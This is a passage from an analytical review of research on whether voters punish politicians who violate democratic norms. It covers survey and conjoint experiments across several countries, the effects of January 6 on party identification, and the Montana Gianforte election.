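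In a four-country experiment by Dollbaum and colleagues, respondents disapproved more of violations of deliberative norms than of threats to elections. People with stronger populist attitudes were more tolerant of violations of electoral democracy but less tolerant of violations of deliberative norms. They appear to care about some norms, but a leader who attacked the electoral system might lose little of their approval.

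People can hold populist attitudes without supporting the radical right, and those who disapprove of a politician's violations may still vote for that politician. In Labarre and Christoffersen's American survey, people with stronger populist attitudes were less supportive of letting Trump break the law. The effect of populist attitudes may depend on whether people see the leader as fighting the establishment or as part of it.

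### Whether winning makes people less democratic

Another possibility is that supporters of any party become tolerant of violations of democracy once it wins. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) examined this with surveys from 35 elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a strong leader is good even if he bends the rules to get things done, and that the will of the majority should prevail even over minority rights.

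People who had voted for the governing parties agreed with both statements more than other voters did, but by only 0.06 points once the researchers accounted for the size of the party each person had voted for. The gap in satisfaction with democracy was about three times as large. Affective polarization widened the gap in satisfaction but had no detectable effect on the gap in support for norms.

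Winners and losers may differ in other ways, so Tomic and colleagues also looked for elections in which winners became losers, or losers became winners, during a survey. After New Zealand's 2017 election, most people expected the National Party to stay in power. Then a smaller party, New Zealand First, chose to govern with Labour instead. By then, 1,019 people had taken the survey, and another 789 took it afterwards.

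Labour voters interviewed after the announcement were about a fifth of a standard deviation more favorable to a leader who bends the rules. Their views on minority rights did not differ, nor did National voters' answers to either question. In Chile, Gabriel Boric's victory in the 2021 presidential runoff did not change either side's support for democratic norms, even among the most polarized voters.

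These small gaps contrast with the 16-point gap that Littvay and colleagues found when they asked Americans whether a president may shut down Congress. An important difference is that the American question asks about "the president", so people probably think of the one in office. The international survey asks about strong leaders in general, so a Labour voter might picture someone other than her own prime minister.

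A small gap between winners and losers also doesn't mean that either group firmly supports democratic limits. The average answer about a leader who bends the rules was 2.82, slightly below the midpoint of 3. Non-voters viewed such a leader about as favorably as winners did, which fits the European finding about people who have disengaged from politics.

Tomic and colleagues suggest that where winners tolerate violations, they were already less committed to democracy before their party won. The seven-country experiment supports this. If so, an election is dangerous when it gives power to a party with undemocratic supporters, because they won't restrain it. But the study mostly covers fairly strong democracies in Europe and the Americas. Supporters' views could also change more over years of backsliding than in the weeks after an election.

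### Younger and older voters

In Frederiksen's 17 samples, older voters punished undemocratic candidates more than younger voters did. The youngest respondents reduced their support by the equivalent of only 0.5 to 1 point and the oldest by 8 to 12 points, with the reduction growing fairly steadily with age. The age difference was even larger when he analyzed data from eight studies by other researchers, including Graham and Svolik.

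Inattention to the survey is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern remained when Frederiksen took attentiveness into account. Inattention would also weaken young people's reaction to anything in a candidate's description, but they reacted more strongly than older respondents to candidates who wanted to restrict immigration, abortion or gay marriage. They seem to have different priorities rather than no interest in the choice. Party loyalty is an unlikely explanation too, since a candidate's party influenced older people more.

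*Are the Young Undemocratic?*, a candidate-choice experiment with 1,030 Finns from four generations, found that younger Finns were not systematically less committed to democratic norms than older ones, although the generations reacted differently to some violations. The sample is small for comparing four generations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Frederiksen's experiments all took place between 2020 and 2022, so they can't show whether young voters will punish violations of democracy more as they age. If young voters don't, the electoral check will weaken as they replace older voters.

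### More than two parties

Aarslew's results from Denmark and Mexico suggested that a party that cheats keeps votes because its supporters dislike the alternative. If so, an undemocratic candidate should lose more votes when his supporters have a third party to turn to. Frederiksen tested this in England in 2022 with Labour and Conservative supporters, many of whom dislike the Liberal Democrats less than they dislike the other main party.

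In one experiment, some respondents saw only a Labour and a Conservative candidate, while others could also choose a Liberal Democrat. In the other, all three parties were on the ballot, and respondents read that the Liberal Democrats had either a real chance of winning the seat or no chance. The candidates' backgrounds came from 18 real contests in the 2019 general election.

Respondents punished an undemocratic candidate of their own party just as much when they had two realistic options as when they had three. With three options, some of those who defected chose the Liberal Democrats instead of the main opponent.

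In Britain, the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, so a violator could benefit if the voters who leave him choose a third candidate over his main opponent. Suppose he leads by 56 votes to 44, then loses ten votes because of a violation. He loses by 46 to 54 if all ten go to his main opponent, but wins with 46 votes to 44 and 10 if they go to a third candidate.

The experiment tests only one kind of third party, one positioned between the two large parties. A Conservative with strong views on immigration may find the Liberal Democrats nearly as unappealing as Labour. A new party politically close to the violator's own would be a stronger test. Hungary's 2026 election, in which a former insider of the ruling party defeated Orbán, suggests that such a challenger can succeed.

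Finland has more parties and less hostility between them than the United States, yet the same trade-off appears there. *Guardians of Democracy or Passive Bystanders?* found that some groups of Finns were willing to condone a leader who questioned the legitimacy of the opposition or the independence of judges when they benefited politically. A larger Finnish experiment with 2,406 people, *Does Democratic Backsliding Depend on the Policy Issue?*, also found strong evidence that people put favored policies ahead of democratic norms.

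In the 1,030-person Finnish study, citizens who were satisfied with how democracy works were more likely to punish a violation than dissatisfied ones, contrary to some scholars' hope that critical citizens would be the most alert in defending democracy. That is worrying for countries where democracy is in decline, because Tomic and colleagues found that people there are less satisfied with it. However, the punishment may be caused by trust in courts or other attitudes that go along with satisfaction, rather than by satisfaction itself.

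Leaders can influence views of democracy even where few people have a strong partisan identity, so weak party loyalties don't guarantee resistance either. Indonesian politics has traditionally relied more on patronage than on party loyalty, but it has become more ideologically polarized. In four experiments, Fossati and colleagues found that Indonesians became more willing to accept illiberal measures when they received cues from parties and leaders. The experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show how many people would stay with an undemocratic candidate at an election.

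### Old democracies and young ones

Frederiksen compared governments' approval ratings in 43 countries with experts' judgments of how democratically those governments behaved. In young democracies, leaders lost considerable approval when they behaved undemocratically. As countries gained experience with democracy, the loss shrank and eventually disappeared.

He compared each country with itself over time, for instance Hungarians' reactions in 2018 with their reactions in 1992. Lasting differences between countries, such as history or culture, therefore cannot explain the result. This result fits what happened in Venezuela, Poland, Hungary and Turkey, where voters chose undemocratic governments many years after the transition to democracy.

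In *When democratic experience distorts democracy*, Frederiksen suggests that people in older democracies grow complacent. They see courts and other institutions deal with threats, and come to believe that their democracy could not collapse. They also develop firmer ties to parties, and fewer of them remember life under a dictatorship.

Frederiksen later tested the complacency explanation by telling people in ten countries that democracy was vulnerable and could break down. This made them see democracy as more vulnerable, but it hardly increased their opposition to undemocratic politicians. The result makes complacency a less likely explanation, although a short text may be too weak to undo a lifetime of feeling safe. Frederiksen suggests memories of dictatorship and party ties as possible alternatives.

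The 43-country study has another weakness that the experiments don't share. Governments choose when to violate democracy, and a leader may wait until he is popular enough to get away with it. His approval would then stay high during the violation even if some voters objected. The study also provides little evidence about the most established democracies, such as Denmark, because their governments have committed too few violations to analyze.

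This result may be compatible with Scoggins's, although Scoggins found the apparent opposite, that old democracies are safe and some new ones are at risk. Frederiksen measured how much approval a leader loses, while Scoggins asked whether enough voters leave to defeat him. A dominant leader in a young democracy whose approval falls from 75% to 65% has lost considerable support but would probably still win the next election.

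## Disapproval that does not change the vote

A leader's supporters can condemn his violation of democracy and vote for him again. So far these voters have counted as tolerating the violation, but they might behave quite differently from voters who approve of it if they could object without helping the other party.

### A second vote in Poland

In most candidate-choice experiments, respondents learn about a violation before they vote. Real voters usually elect a politician first, see what he does in office, and can respond only at the next election. The Polish experiment in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*, by the political scientist Marc Jacob, follows the real-world order.

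Respondents chose between a PiS candidate and one from Civic Coalition, the main liberal alliance, in an invented runoff, and then learned whether their candidate had won. Some winning candidates refused to appoint members of another party to the Electoral Commission, and some losing candidates refused to concede. Respondents said whether they approved of their candidate's behavior and how democratic they thought it was, and then whether they would support him at the next election.

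Respondents generally disapproved, but this had little or no effect on their second vote. Better-informed and more liberal respondents were more critical, but they did not withdraw their votes either. This is more discouraging than Wunsch and colleagues' finding that Poles with a strong liberal idea of democracy did punish non-liberal candidates.

The order of events may explain the difference. Jacob's respondents had picked their candidate only minutes before hearing about the violation. Because people like to appear consistent, this could exaggerate their loyalty. But people who have voted for a real leader may also feel committed to him, so having respondents choose first could make the experiment more realistic.

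### Whether to call this tolerance

Calling this tolerance fits ordinary usage, because people tolerate only what they object to. Someone who is glad that the opposition has lost its seats on the commission supports the violation. A reluctant vote helps the leader as much as an enthusiastic one, and if he wins, his allies keep control of the commission.

The case against calling these voters tolerant is that they are choosing who should govern and cannot use their ballots to reject a single act. A Civic Coalition voter may think that her candidate has damaged the commission and that PiS would damage it more. She could then vote for him because she cares about fair elections. Calling her tolerant suggests that she would put up with the violation even if she could oppose it without electing PiS, and her vote is not evidence of that.

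The word accurately describes her vote but is a poor basis for predicting what she would do next. She might support a primary challenger, vote for a small party or stay home, whereas a voter who approved of the violation would have no reason to do any of these.

### Few people endorse violations

Americans rarely endorse violations, even by their own party. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, analyzed about 45,000 responses to weekly surveys between September 2022 and October 2023. The share who agreed with each violation was:

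- 18.5% for letting the government censor media that mostly attack their own party
- 15.7% for putting the party above election rules and the Constitution when its candidate disputes a result
- 12.2% for sometimes ignoring rulings by judges whom the other party's presidents appointed
- 8.4% for cutting polling stations in the other party's areas

Democrats and Republicans differed by at most 5.2 points on any of these violations. Most partisans who endorsed a violation endorsed only one, and which one varied from person to person, so few seem to reject democratic rules in general.

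Holliday and colleagues found that few Americans endorse violations of democracy. They conclude that Americans overwhelmingly oppose such violations, but their percentages don't show this because they group neutral answers with disagreement.

Politicians are much more willing to break the rules than their voters are to endorse breaking them. In January 2021, 139 of the 211 House Republicans who voted on certifying the presidential election, or 66%, backed objections to the results. In the surveys, only 19.8% of Republicans would put the party above election rules in a disputed election. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey question was more general and came more than a year later. But people whose representative had voted to overturn the election were no more likely than others to endorse putting the party first, which suggests that these representatives were not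 simply following local opinion.

Voters can disapprove of a violation and still vote for the candidate who commits it. Fewer than one American in ten endorses closing polling stations in the other party's areas, yet in Graham and Svolik's experiment a candidate kept most of his own party's voters after a violation of this kind. Holliday and colleagues argue that Americans already value democracy but need persuading to act on that commitment when they vote.

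### What happens to party attachment

Disapproval that does not change people's votes may still change how they feel about their party. Three American experiments, run between December 2021 and December 2022 with about 8,800 people in total, measured both.

In the first experiment, respondents read about an invented election in their state. Either the Democrats or the Republicans had won, and they had done so fairly, by spreading misinformation, or through mail-in ballot fraud. Respondents rated their support for each party "based on the text you just read" and said how they would vote if the same candidates ran again two years later.

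The second experiment covered only violations by the respondent's own party, and replaced the ballot fraud with gerrymandering. Respondents were not told that the new districts were illegitimate, so they had to judge for themselves. In the third, respondents read about the gerrymandering in a mock article from either Fox News or MSNBC. Fox is the friendly source for Republicans and the hostile one for Democrats, and MSNBC is the reverse.

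The table shows how each violation by a respondent's own party changed the results, compared with a fair win. Attachment is in points out of 100.

| Violation by own party | Votes for the other party | Attachment to own party | Feeling toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or ballot fraud | +6.4 | −28 | +8 |
| Gerrymandering, no news source | +2 | −4.4 | No clear change |
| Gerrymandering, friendly source | +3 | −4 | No clear change |
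| Gerrymandering, hostile source | No clear change | About −2, possibly chance | No clear change |

Blatant cheating by a party lowered voters' attachment to it by more than a quarter of the scale, but moved only about one voter in sixteen to the other side. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Even people who denied that Joe Biden had legitimately won in 2020 reacted as strongly as others to blatant cheating by their own party, though they minded gerrymandering less.

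Cheating by the other party lowered respondents' feelings toward that party by 16 points and raised their attachment to their own party by 7. A leader caught cheating therefore has a reason to accuse his opponents of the same thing. But no respondent read about cheating by both sides, so the experiments can't show how much warmth he would regain.

The results for news sources fit the idea that people discount bad news about their party from outlets they distrust, but the evidence is thin. Only the difference in votes between friendly and hostile sources was statistically significant, and 31% of respondents could not recall which outlet they had read. Outside an experiment, people also choose their news, so many would never see a report from a hostile outlet, and a friendly outlet might not publish one.

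### Why attachment falls further than the vote

Suppose a voter rates her own party at 80 and the other party at 25, close to the averages in these experiments. If blatant cheating by her party has the average effect on her, her rating of it falls to 52 and her rating of the other party rises to 33. Her party's lead shrinks from 55 points to 19, but she still prefers it and votes for it. Only a voter whose party started less than 36 points ahead would now prefer the other party and switch her vote.

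The vote measure also left out respondents who abandoned their party's candidate for an independent. More of the defectors chose an independent than the other party, so the candidate's total loss from blatant cheating was probably more than double the 6.4 points.

Part of the gap may come from the questions. One was about respondents' reactions to the text, so they were likely to focus on the cheating. The other was about an election two years away, when they could expect other issues to matter. Expressing disappointment in a survey also takes little effort. The results did not appear to come from people who tend to say what others want to hear, but they don't show how long the disappointment would last.

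Events since then suggest that a small loss of attachment can disappear once leaders defend the violation. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 66% of Republican voters approved of their party's plans to redraw districts for an advantage in the 2026 elections, and 11% disapproved. California's voters approved new congressional maps in response to Republican redistricting in Texas. In both cases people heard their own side justify the plan, and the experiments had left out such justifications. A party would certainly try to defend blatant fraud too, though that would be harder.

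### Staying home

A voter who is unwilling to support either candidate may not vote. Svolik adds this possibility to the earlier model by assuming that people vote to express support for the candidate they prefer. Voting takes effort, so they turn out only if they see enough difference between the candidates.

Suppose a voter turns out only if she prefers one candidate by at least 1 point, and a candidate's violation lowers every voter's rating of that candidate by 3 points. The table compares what different voters would do in an experiment that forces a choice and in an election where they can abstain.

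| His lead with this voter before the violation | His lead afterwards | If she must choose | If she can stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Votes for him | Votes for him |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | Votes for him | Stays home |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | Votes for his rival | Stays home |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | Votes for his rival | Votes for his rival |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | Votes for his rival | Votes for his rival |

A forced choice can therefore be wrong in both directions. It records the second voter as fully loyal, although he would lose her vote, and the third as a defector, although she would not help his rival. (The last voter would not have turned out at all if he had kept a clean record.)

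A smaller violation, worth 1.5 points, would not make any of his voters switch. Each had preferred him by at least 1 point, so his rival could end up at most half a point ahead, which isn't enough to make anyone turn out for the rival. Those who had preferred him by less than 2.5 points would stay home. In this model, his voters start to switch only when the violation is worth more than twice the difference needed to make someone vote. A study that counted only defections to the other party could find no punishment even though the leader was losing votes.

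Svolik compared these predictions with the 2019 mayoral election in Istanbul, which the authorities annulled and reran after the governing AKP narrowly lost. He found that opponents of the AKP punished it mainly by turning out after not voting the first time, moderates by switching sides, and AKP supporters by staying home. Vote switching accounted for about half of the punishment, but his sources differ on how much new turnout and abstention each contributed.

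This fits the turnout answers in Graham and Svolik's survey, where an undemocratic candidate's strongest supporters were the most likely to say they would abstain. These same voters appear the most loyal when they have to choose between two candidates. But they were only stating an intention, and it is easier to say you will stay home on principle than to do it when the other party might win.

Abstention also has limits as a defense of democracy. A leader with a large enough majority can still win if some of his supporters stay home. He may find it easier to win back someone who stayed home than someone who voted for his opponent.

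### Whether the loss lasts

The attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 let researchers test whether a real violation weakens party attachment for longer than a survey lasts. In *Do Violent Protests Affect Expressions of Party Identity?*, Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen (2022) followed about 117,000 American Twitter users whose profile descriptions had mentioned a party or its leaders. They checked each profile daily for terms such as "Republican" or "MAGA".

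In the three weeks after the attack, 7% of Republican users removed such terms, compared with 1% of Democrats. The figure had been about 0.5% in both parties in the three weeks before the attack, and 2% in both after Trump's election defeat, so the defeat alone does not explain the Republican removals. Almost two months later, only 6% of the Republicans who had removed the terms in the first week had put any back.

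Some people may have removed the terms to avoid embarrassment while feeling as Republican as ever. Eady and colleagues reasoned that this would be most common among users with recognizable names, but those users were no more likely than others to change their profiles. The result also held when the researchers excluded people who had deleted tweets on the same day and who may have feared prosecution. The users in the study were unusually engaged in politics, and engaged people rarely change party, which makes the drop more striking. Still, about 93% of the Republicans left their profiles as they were.

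Surveys found a larger drop at first. *Do Violations of Democratic Norms Change Political Attitudes?* (2023) surveyed 900 employed people between January 5 and 9, 2021, and found that those interviewed in the hours after the attack were about 10 points less likely to identify as Republicans. The political scientist Sam van Noort compared people interviewed before and after the attack in a national Gallup survey that happened to be under way. Republican identification fell by about 11 points, to 78% of its pre-attack level, according to Dolan (2024), in *January 6 quasi-experiment reveals limited impact of anti-democratic actions on Republican Party*. By February it had recovered to 93% of its pre-attack level.

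The quick recovery in the surveys and the lasting change on Twitter could both be right. Most people who stopped calling themselves Republicans in the first days soon called themselves Republicans again, while a smaller group seems to have left for longer. Twitter profiles may overstate how long they stayed away, because someone who had returned to the party by March might not have updated her profile.

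Republican leaders also gave people reasons to return. Eady and colleagues note that Mitch McConnell, the party's leader in the Senate, strongly criticized Trump after the attack but five months later tried to block a commission to investigate it. Their data end in March 2021, so they cannot show whether the change in tone brought any of these users back.

A still more extreme event might have a larger effect. Researchers can't stage one, so in *Americans can imagine changing partisan affiliation*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2025) asked people to imagine one. They had already tried ordinary persuasion, including a Minnesota campaign of postcards, phone calls and text messages that moved party identification by less than a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale.

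In two further experiments, with 988 and 3,050 respondents, people read a series of scenarios and said what their party identification would be if each one happened. In one scenario, armed Trump supporters killed unarmed Biden supporters on Election Day. In another, Biden's government interned Trump campaign officials and their families, and many of them died. Some respondents read only scenarios that favored the Democrats, others read only those that favored the Republicans, and a control group read scenarios in which little changed.

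When the scenarios favored the other party, 12% of partisans said they would switch to it, compared with 5% in the control group. That 7-point difference is comparable, on the same scale, to the largest shifts in party identification that pollsters have recorded in the United States. Still, the great majority could not imagine changing sides. Even the scenario with camps for Trump officials, which had the largest effect, moved the average answer only about one point toward the Republicans.

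After the scenarios, respondents gave their actual party identification, and it had not changed. Nothing had happened to make them leave their party, so this does not mean that the effect of a real catastrophe would fade as quickly. It is still unclear whether people can predict their own reactions. Coppock and colleagues cite an earlier test in which they could. Democrats predicted that a legislator's role in blocking protection for staff who reported sexual misconduct would lower their support by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, and when researchers assigned the information at random, support fell by 0.95. But a scandal involving one legislator is much closer to people's experience than mass killing by their own government.

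A small lasting loss of attachment could still matter if something else goes wrong. The voter whose party was 55 points ahead before it cheated and 19 points ahead afterwards might leave over a recession that she would once have forgiven. Jacob's dissertation, *The Role of Citizens in Democratic Backsliding* (2023), examined which voters left PiS after it began to weaken Polish democracy in 2015. The party lost votes because of economic disappointment and won votes through generous welfare programs, while voters' views on democracy played a smaller part. If the attacks on the courts had first made some of these voters less attached to PiS, their departure would look like a response to the economy even though both had caused it. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that most of the voters who left did so only because of the economy.

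## Whether survey choices predict real elections

Almost all the penalties described so far come from surveys in which people choose between invented candidates. Respondents may punish an invented candidate more than they would a real one because they lose nothing by doing so, or less because a line in a table lacks the force of weeks of news coverage and attack ads. One American election came close to an experiment on this question, and several later elections offer weaker evidence.

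### A warning from research on corruption

Experiments on corruption have found that voters punish it far more in surveys than in real elections. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) pooled survey experiments with field experiments, in which researchers gave voters information about real politicians before an election. Corrupt politicians lost about 32 percentage points of vote share in the surveys and, on average, nothing in the field experiments.

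Incerti thinks the survey figure is probably too high. Respondents know they are supposed to condemn corruption, and they lose little by rejecting an invented mayor. A voter who rejects a real mayor may lose someone who shares her politics or runs the town well. Surveys also tend to present guilt as a fact, whereas a real mayor would deny it, blame a subordinate and accuse the newspaper of bias.

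Field experiments may understate how much voters punish corruption when they learn of it. Many voters in these experiments never received or read the information, and some of it was too weak to change anyone's mind. If one voter in ten reads a leaflet, and the mayor's support among those readers drops by 10 points, he loses only 1 point overall. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) combined six coordinated field experiments, which were not limited to corruption, and found no evidence overall that such campaigns affect how people vote.

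The penalties for violating democracy may be less illusory than those for corruption. Incerti argues that conjoint experiments, the main method in this literature, have an advantage over simpler surveys because the respectable answer can involve a trade-off, if only a hypothetical one. A respondent who wants to reject the corrupt candidate may have to accept a rival whose policies she dislikes. She can also choose the corrupt candidate without embarrassment, since nobody can tell whether she chose him for his tax plan. The penalty of 11.7 points in Graham and Svolik's experiment is far below the 32 points for corruption.

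There is also some direct evidence that conjoints can predict behavior. Some Swiss towns used to vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. In 2015, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared the results with survey answers about invented applicants. The applicants' characteristics had similar effects in both, and of the survey designs they tried, a conjoint with pairs of applicants came closest to the real votes. But Swiss voters could reject an applicant without giving up a party or leader they supported, and party loyalty is what mainly protects politicians who violate democracy.

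### Real leaders and invented ones

The invented candidates in these experiments have party labels but no followers. Frederiksen, Le Corre Juratic and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Udemokratisk adfærd fra den virkelige verden* (Danish for "undemocratic behavior from the real world"). In spring 2024, they surveyed 17,148 people in six countries. Half read about something a real leader had done, such as Jair Bolsonaro's refusal to accept his defeat in Brazil's 2022 election. The other half read about a future leader of one of their country's two largest parties, who either made false claims of fraud or manipulated the electoral system. Respondents then said on a four-point scale whether they supported or opposed the behavior.

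| Country | Real violation | Opposed the real one | Opposed an invented one |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Narendra Modi's restrictions on the opposition | 24.8% | 36.5% |
| Poland | PiS's manipulation of the electoral system | 39.2% | 77.8% |
| Mexico | Andrés Manuel López Obrador's manipulation of the electoral system | 41.9% | 62.1% |
| Brazil | Bolsonaro's refusal to accept defeat | 58.9% | 71.4% |
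| United States | Donald Trump's refusal to accept defeat | 59.9% | 64.2% |
| Hungary | Viktor Orbán's manipulation of the electoral system | 64.4% | 71.8% |
| All six | | 47.5% | 63.7% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents opposed the invented violations, but slightly less than half opposed the real ones. Part of the gap could arise because the real leader always came from the same party, while the invented leader's party varied at random. But the gap remained among supporters of the leader's own party. Bolsonaro's voters overwhelmingly supported his claims of fraud, yet most opposed similar claims by an unnamed future leader of his party.

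The small American gap may be misleading. Supporters and opponents disagreed more about real violations than about invented ones everywhere except India, so Trump's name could make Republicans more lenient and Democrats stricter while barely changing the average.

These results suggest that experiments with unknown candidates overstate how much the public objects when a popular leader breaks the rules. They don't show how many votes he would lose, because the researchers measured attitudes toward the act rather than vote choice. Supporters of a real leader have also had years to hear his side's arguments, so some of their support may reflect a belief that the election really was stolen, rather than greater tolerance of the same offense.

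Opinions about real violations can change, however. About half a year later, Frederiksen and colleagues interviewed 4,459 of the respondents again, this time without India. Some read the usual arguments against such behavior and were told that most people in their country disapproved of it. Hungarians, for example, read that 75% of their fellow citizens disliked changing electoral institutions for one's own advantage. This information raised opposition to the real violations by 5 points and reduced intentions to vote for the leader or party responsible by 4 points. It had no detectable effect on opposition to the invented violations, perhaps because most people already opposed them.

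The researchers admit presenting their earlier findings selectively. The figures for public disapproval came from the invented scenarios, even for respondents judging a real leader. The effect was also not apparent in the United States, although the study was not designed to measure effects in single countries.

### Why surveys may also understate the penalty

Most violations in candidate-choice experiments are deliberately mild and neutrally worded. A respondent reads one line about the violation and moves on to the next pair of candidates. In a real campaign, the opponent would bring it up in every debate, newspapers might withdraw their endorsements, and members of the candidate's own party might denounce him.

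The same campaign would also give the candidate time to defend himself. Whether publicity increases the penalty therefore depends partly on which side people hear. A leader whose supporters mainly watch friendly news may lose less support than an invented candidate in a survey, whose violation appears without comment.

Careless answers reduce the measured penalty more predictably. Suppose a quarter of respondents' choices are effectively coin flips. A violator who would win 38% of careful choices would then appear to win

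0.75 × 38 + 0.25 × 50 = 41%

so a true penalty of 12 points would look like 9. Random answers also affect the measure of defection. In Graham and Svolik's contests between the parties, a violation cut support for the respondent's own candidate from 63.05% to 54.76%. If a quarter of those choices were random, the true figures would be about 67.4% and 56.3%, and the share of his supporters who left would be 16.4% instead of 13.1%.

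The quarter is only an illustration, but respondents' answers about invented politicians seem unstable. In the six-country study, people answered the same questions twice, half a year apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for real violations and 0.43 for invented ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same order from most to least supportive.) Some people may have changed their minds in the meantime, so this instability may not all be error.

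### What an average says about a majority

Researchers can misread the average effect of an attribute even if every respondent answers honestly and carefully. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that this average can point in the opposite direction from what most voters prefer, because it reflects how strongly people feel as well as how many are on each side.

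Suppose that 60 of 100 voters slightly prefer a candidate who attacks the courts, but care much more about policy. The other 40 never vote for such a candidate. In each contest, a candidate who attacks the courts faces one who respects them. The two have the same policies in half of the contests. In the other half, their policies differ, and a given voter is equally likely to prefer either candidate's policies.

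| Votes for the attacker | The 60 who care most about policy | The 40 who refuse to vote for him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates have the same policies | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Candidates have different policies | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The candidate who attacks the courts wins 45% of the choices, so the conjoint experiment shows a 5-point penalty. But 60% of voters prefer that candidate when the two are otherwise equal, so it would be wrong to report that most voters reject attacks on courts.

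Defenders of the method reply that the 45% is still useful because it is the attacker's average share of the vote in these contests. Real candidates almost always differ in other ways too. Nearly everyone might prefer a candidate born in their own state if the two were otherwise identical, but this preference would hardly affect an election in which people voted mainly on taxes and immigration. Defenders therefore argue that a measure used to predict votes should give more weight to strong preferences.

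Each side is right about a different question. The dispute matters less for democratic violations than for many other attributes, because Svolik has found hardly any groups that reward violations on average. If nobody prefers a violator when all else is equal, the average effect of a violation cannot have the wrong sign, though it can still be a poor guide to who wins.

A party's candidates might expect 70% of the vote in five districts and 52% in five others. If violations reduce their vote share by 8 points in the safe districts and not at all in the close ones, the average loss is 4 points and the party loses no seats. If the 8-point losses are in the close districts instead, the average is still 4 points, but the party loses all five close seats.

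Researchers could estimate the chance of winning directly, but this requires far more data. Even eight attributes with two options each produce 256 possible candidates and 32,640 different pairs. Graham and Svolik's respondents made 21,604 choices between candidates who could be described in many more than 256 ways. Most pairings never appear, let alone often enough to show who would win a majority, so researchers have to rely on a statistical model and its assumptions.

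### How unrealistic candidates distort the average

Assigning candidates' attributes at random lets researchers separate the effects of party, policy and democracy, but it also creates many contests in which voters give up little by punishing a violator.

Few voters in a polarized country face choices as easy as those in Graham and Svolik's experiment, where respondents usually gave up little on policy by choosing the more democratic candidate. Graham and Svolik measured how much closer one candidate's policies were to a respondent's own views, on a scale from −1 to 1. In about 55% of contests, the difference was less than 0.1, so the respondent had almost no policy reason to prefer either candidate. In about 78%, it was less than 0.3, the range in which a majority chose the more democratic candidate.

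The effect on the average is simple to calculate. In the experiment, a violator lost 15.9 points when the platforms were equivalent, and 3.5 points in the contests that most resembled a real general election. A study with equal numbers of both kinds of contest would report a penalty of

0.5 × 15.9 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 9.7 points

If only one contest in ten had equivalent platforms and the other nine were realistic, the same voters would impose a penalty of 4.7 points. Both numbers are correct, but the second is a better estimate for a country where the parties disagree about most things.

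Incerti advises looking at realistic combinations of characteristics instead of the average effect of one. Graham and Svolik did this to arrive at the 3.5-point figure. Researchers can also generate candidates who resemble real ones from the start, or give realistic contests more weight afterwards. But if realism means that every Republican in the experiment is conservative, researchers can no longer tell whether respondents are loyal to the party or to its policies.

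### An assault on the eve of an election

In May 2017, Montana held a special election for its only U.S. House seat. The evening before, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian* who had asked him about health care. The attack dominated the news that night, and by morning the state's three largest newspapers had withdrawn their endorsements of Gianforte. But election officials had already received 92.5% of the absentee ballots. Most voters had therefore made their choice without knowing about the assault, while people who went to the polls on election day could take it into account.

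Because the two groups may have had different politics to begin with, Graham and Svolik compared how much each group's vote had changed since the previous House election in November 2016. Suppose that in one precinct the Republican share fell from 60% to 56% among absentee voters, and from 64% to 56.4% among election-day voters. Without the assault, the share among election-day voters would probably have fallen by the same 4 points as among absentee voters. It fell by 7.6 points, so the estimated effect of the assault is the remaining 3.6.

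Graham and Svolik found that figure across 87 precincts in the five counties that had counted the two kinds of ballot separately. The loss was largest in politically mixed precincts and smaller in strongly Republican ones, and in some of those Gianforte did slightly better among election-day voters. This fits their prediction that committed partisans forgive more. Only nine of the precincts had voted less than 50% Republican in 2016, so the study provides little evidence about Democratic areas.

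Gianforte won by 50.2% to 44.1%, with the rest going to a Libertarian. Absentee ballots made up 73% of the total, so the assault lowered his statewide share by only about 1 point. If everyone had known about it and reacted as election-day voters did in these counties, his share of the two-party vote would have fallen another 2.6 points, from 53.2% to about 50.6%. This calculation is rough, and a small error in the estimate could change who wins in this scenario.

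The 3.6 points are close to the 3.5-point penalty in the realistic survey contests. The match is encouraging, especially after the gap between surveys and field experiments on corruption, but it is partly a coincidence, because most of the violators in the survey had proposed abuses of government power, while Gianforte had hurt someone. A voter could turn against him for being violent or hot-tempered without thinking about press freedom, and Graham and Svolik accept that voters may have seen the assault just as a sign that he was unfit for office.

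The result is also unusual because voters had less than a day to learn about the attack, which may have kept the loss small, and Gianforte and his party had just as little time to win people back. The method works only if the two groups of voters would otherwise have changed in the same way between the two elections, which is hard to guarantee because turnout in a special election differs from turnout in November. Graham and Svolik checked the earlier trend where they could and repeated the analysis using only the precincts where the two groups had moved similarly between 2014 and 2016.

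Precinct totals also can't show who changed their minds. The Republican share falls if Republicans stay home, or if Republicans or independents vote for the Democrat. But the election does show that a shocking act by a candidate can shift real votes by a few points overnight. Montanans still reelected Gianforte in 2018 and elected him governor in 2020, when voters had had ample time to hear about the assault.

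### What a few points are worth

If a candidate loses 3.5 points to an opponent, the margin changes by 7 points, because each voter who switches takes one vote from the candidate and gives one to his rival. A candidate who would have won 53 to 47 loses 49.5 to 50.5. If those voters stay home instead, he still wins 49.5 to 47.

Graham and Svolik calculate from their unrounded estimate that a violation would wipe out a 6.9-point lead. The margin was smaller than this in 5.1% of House districts in 2016 (about 22 of the 435 seats) and 15.2% in 2018 (about 66).

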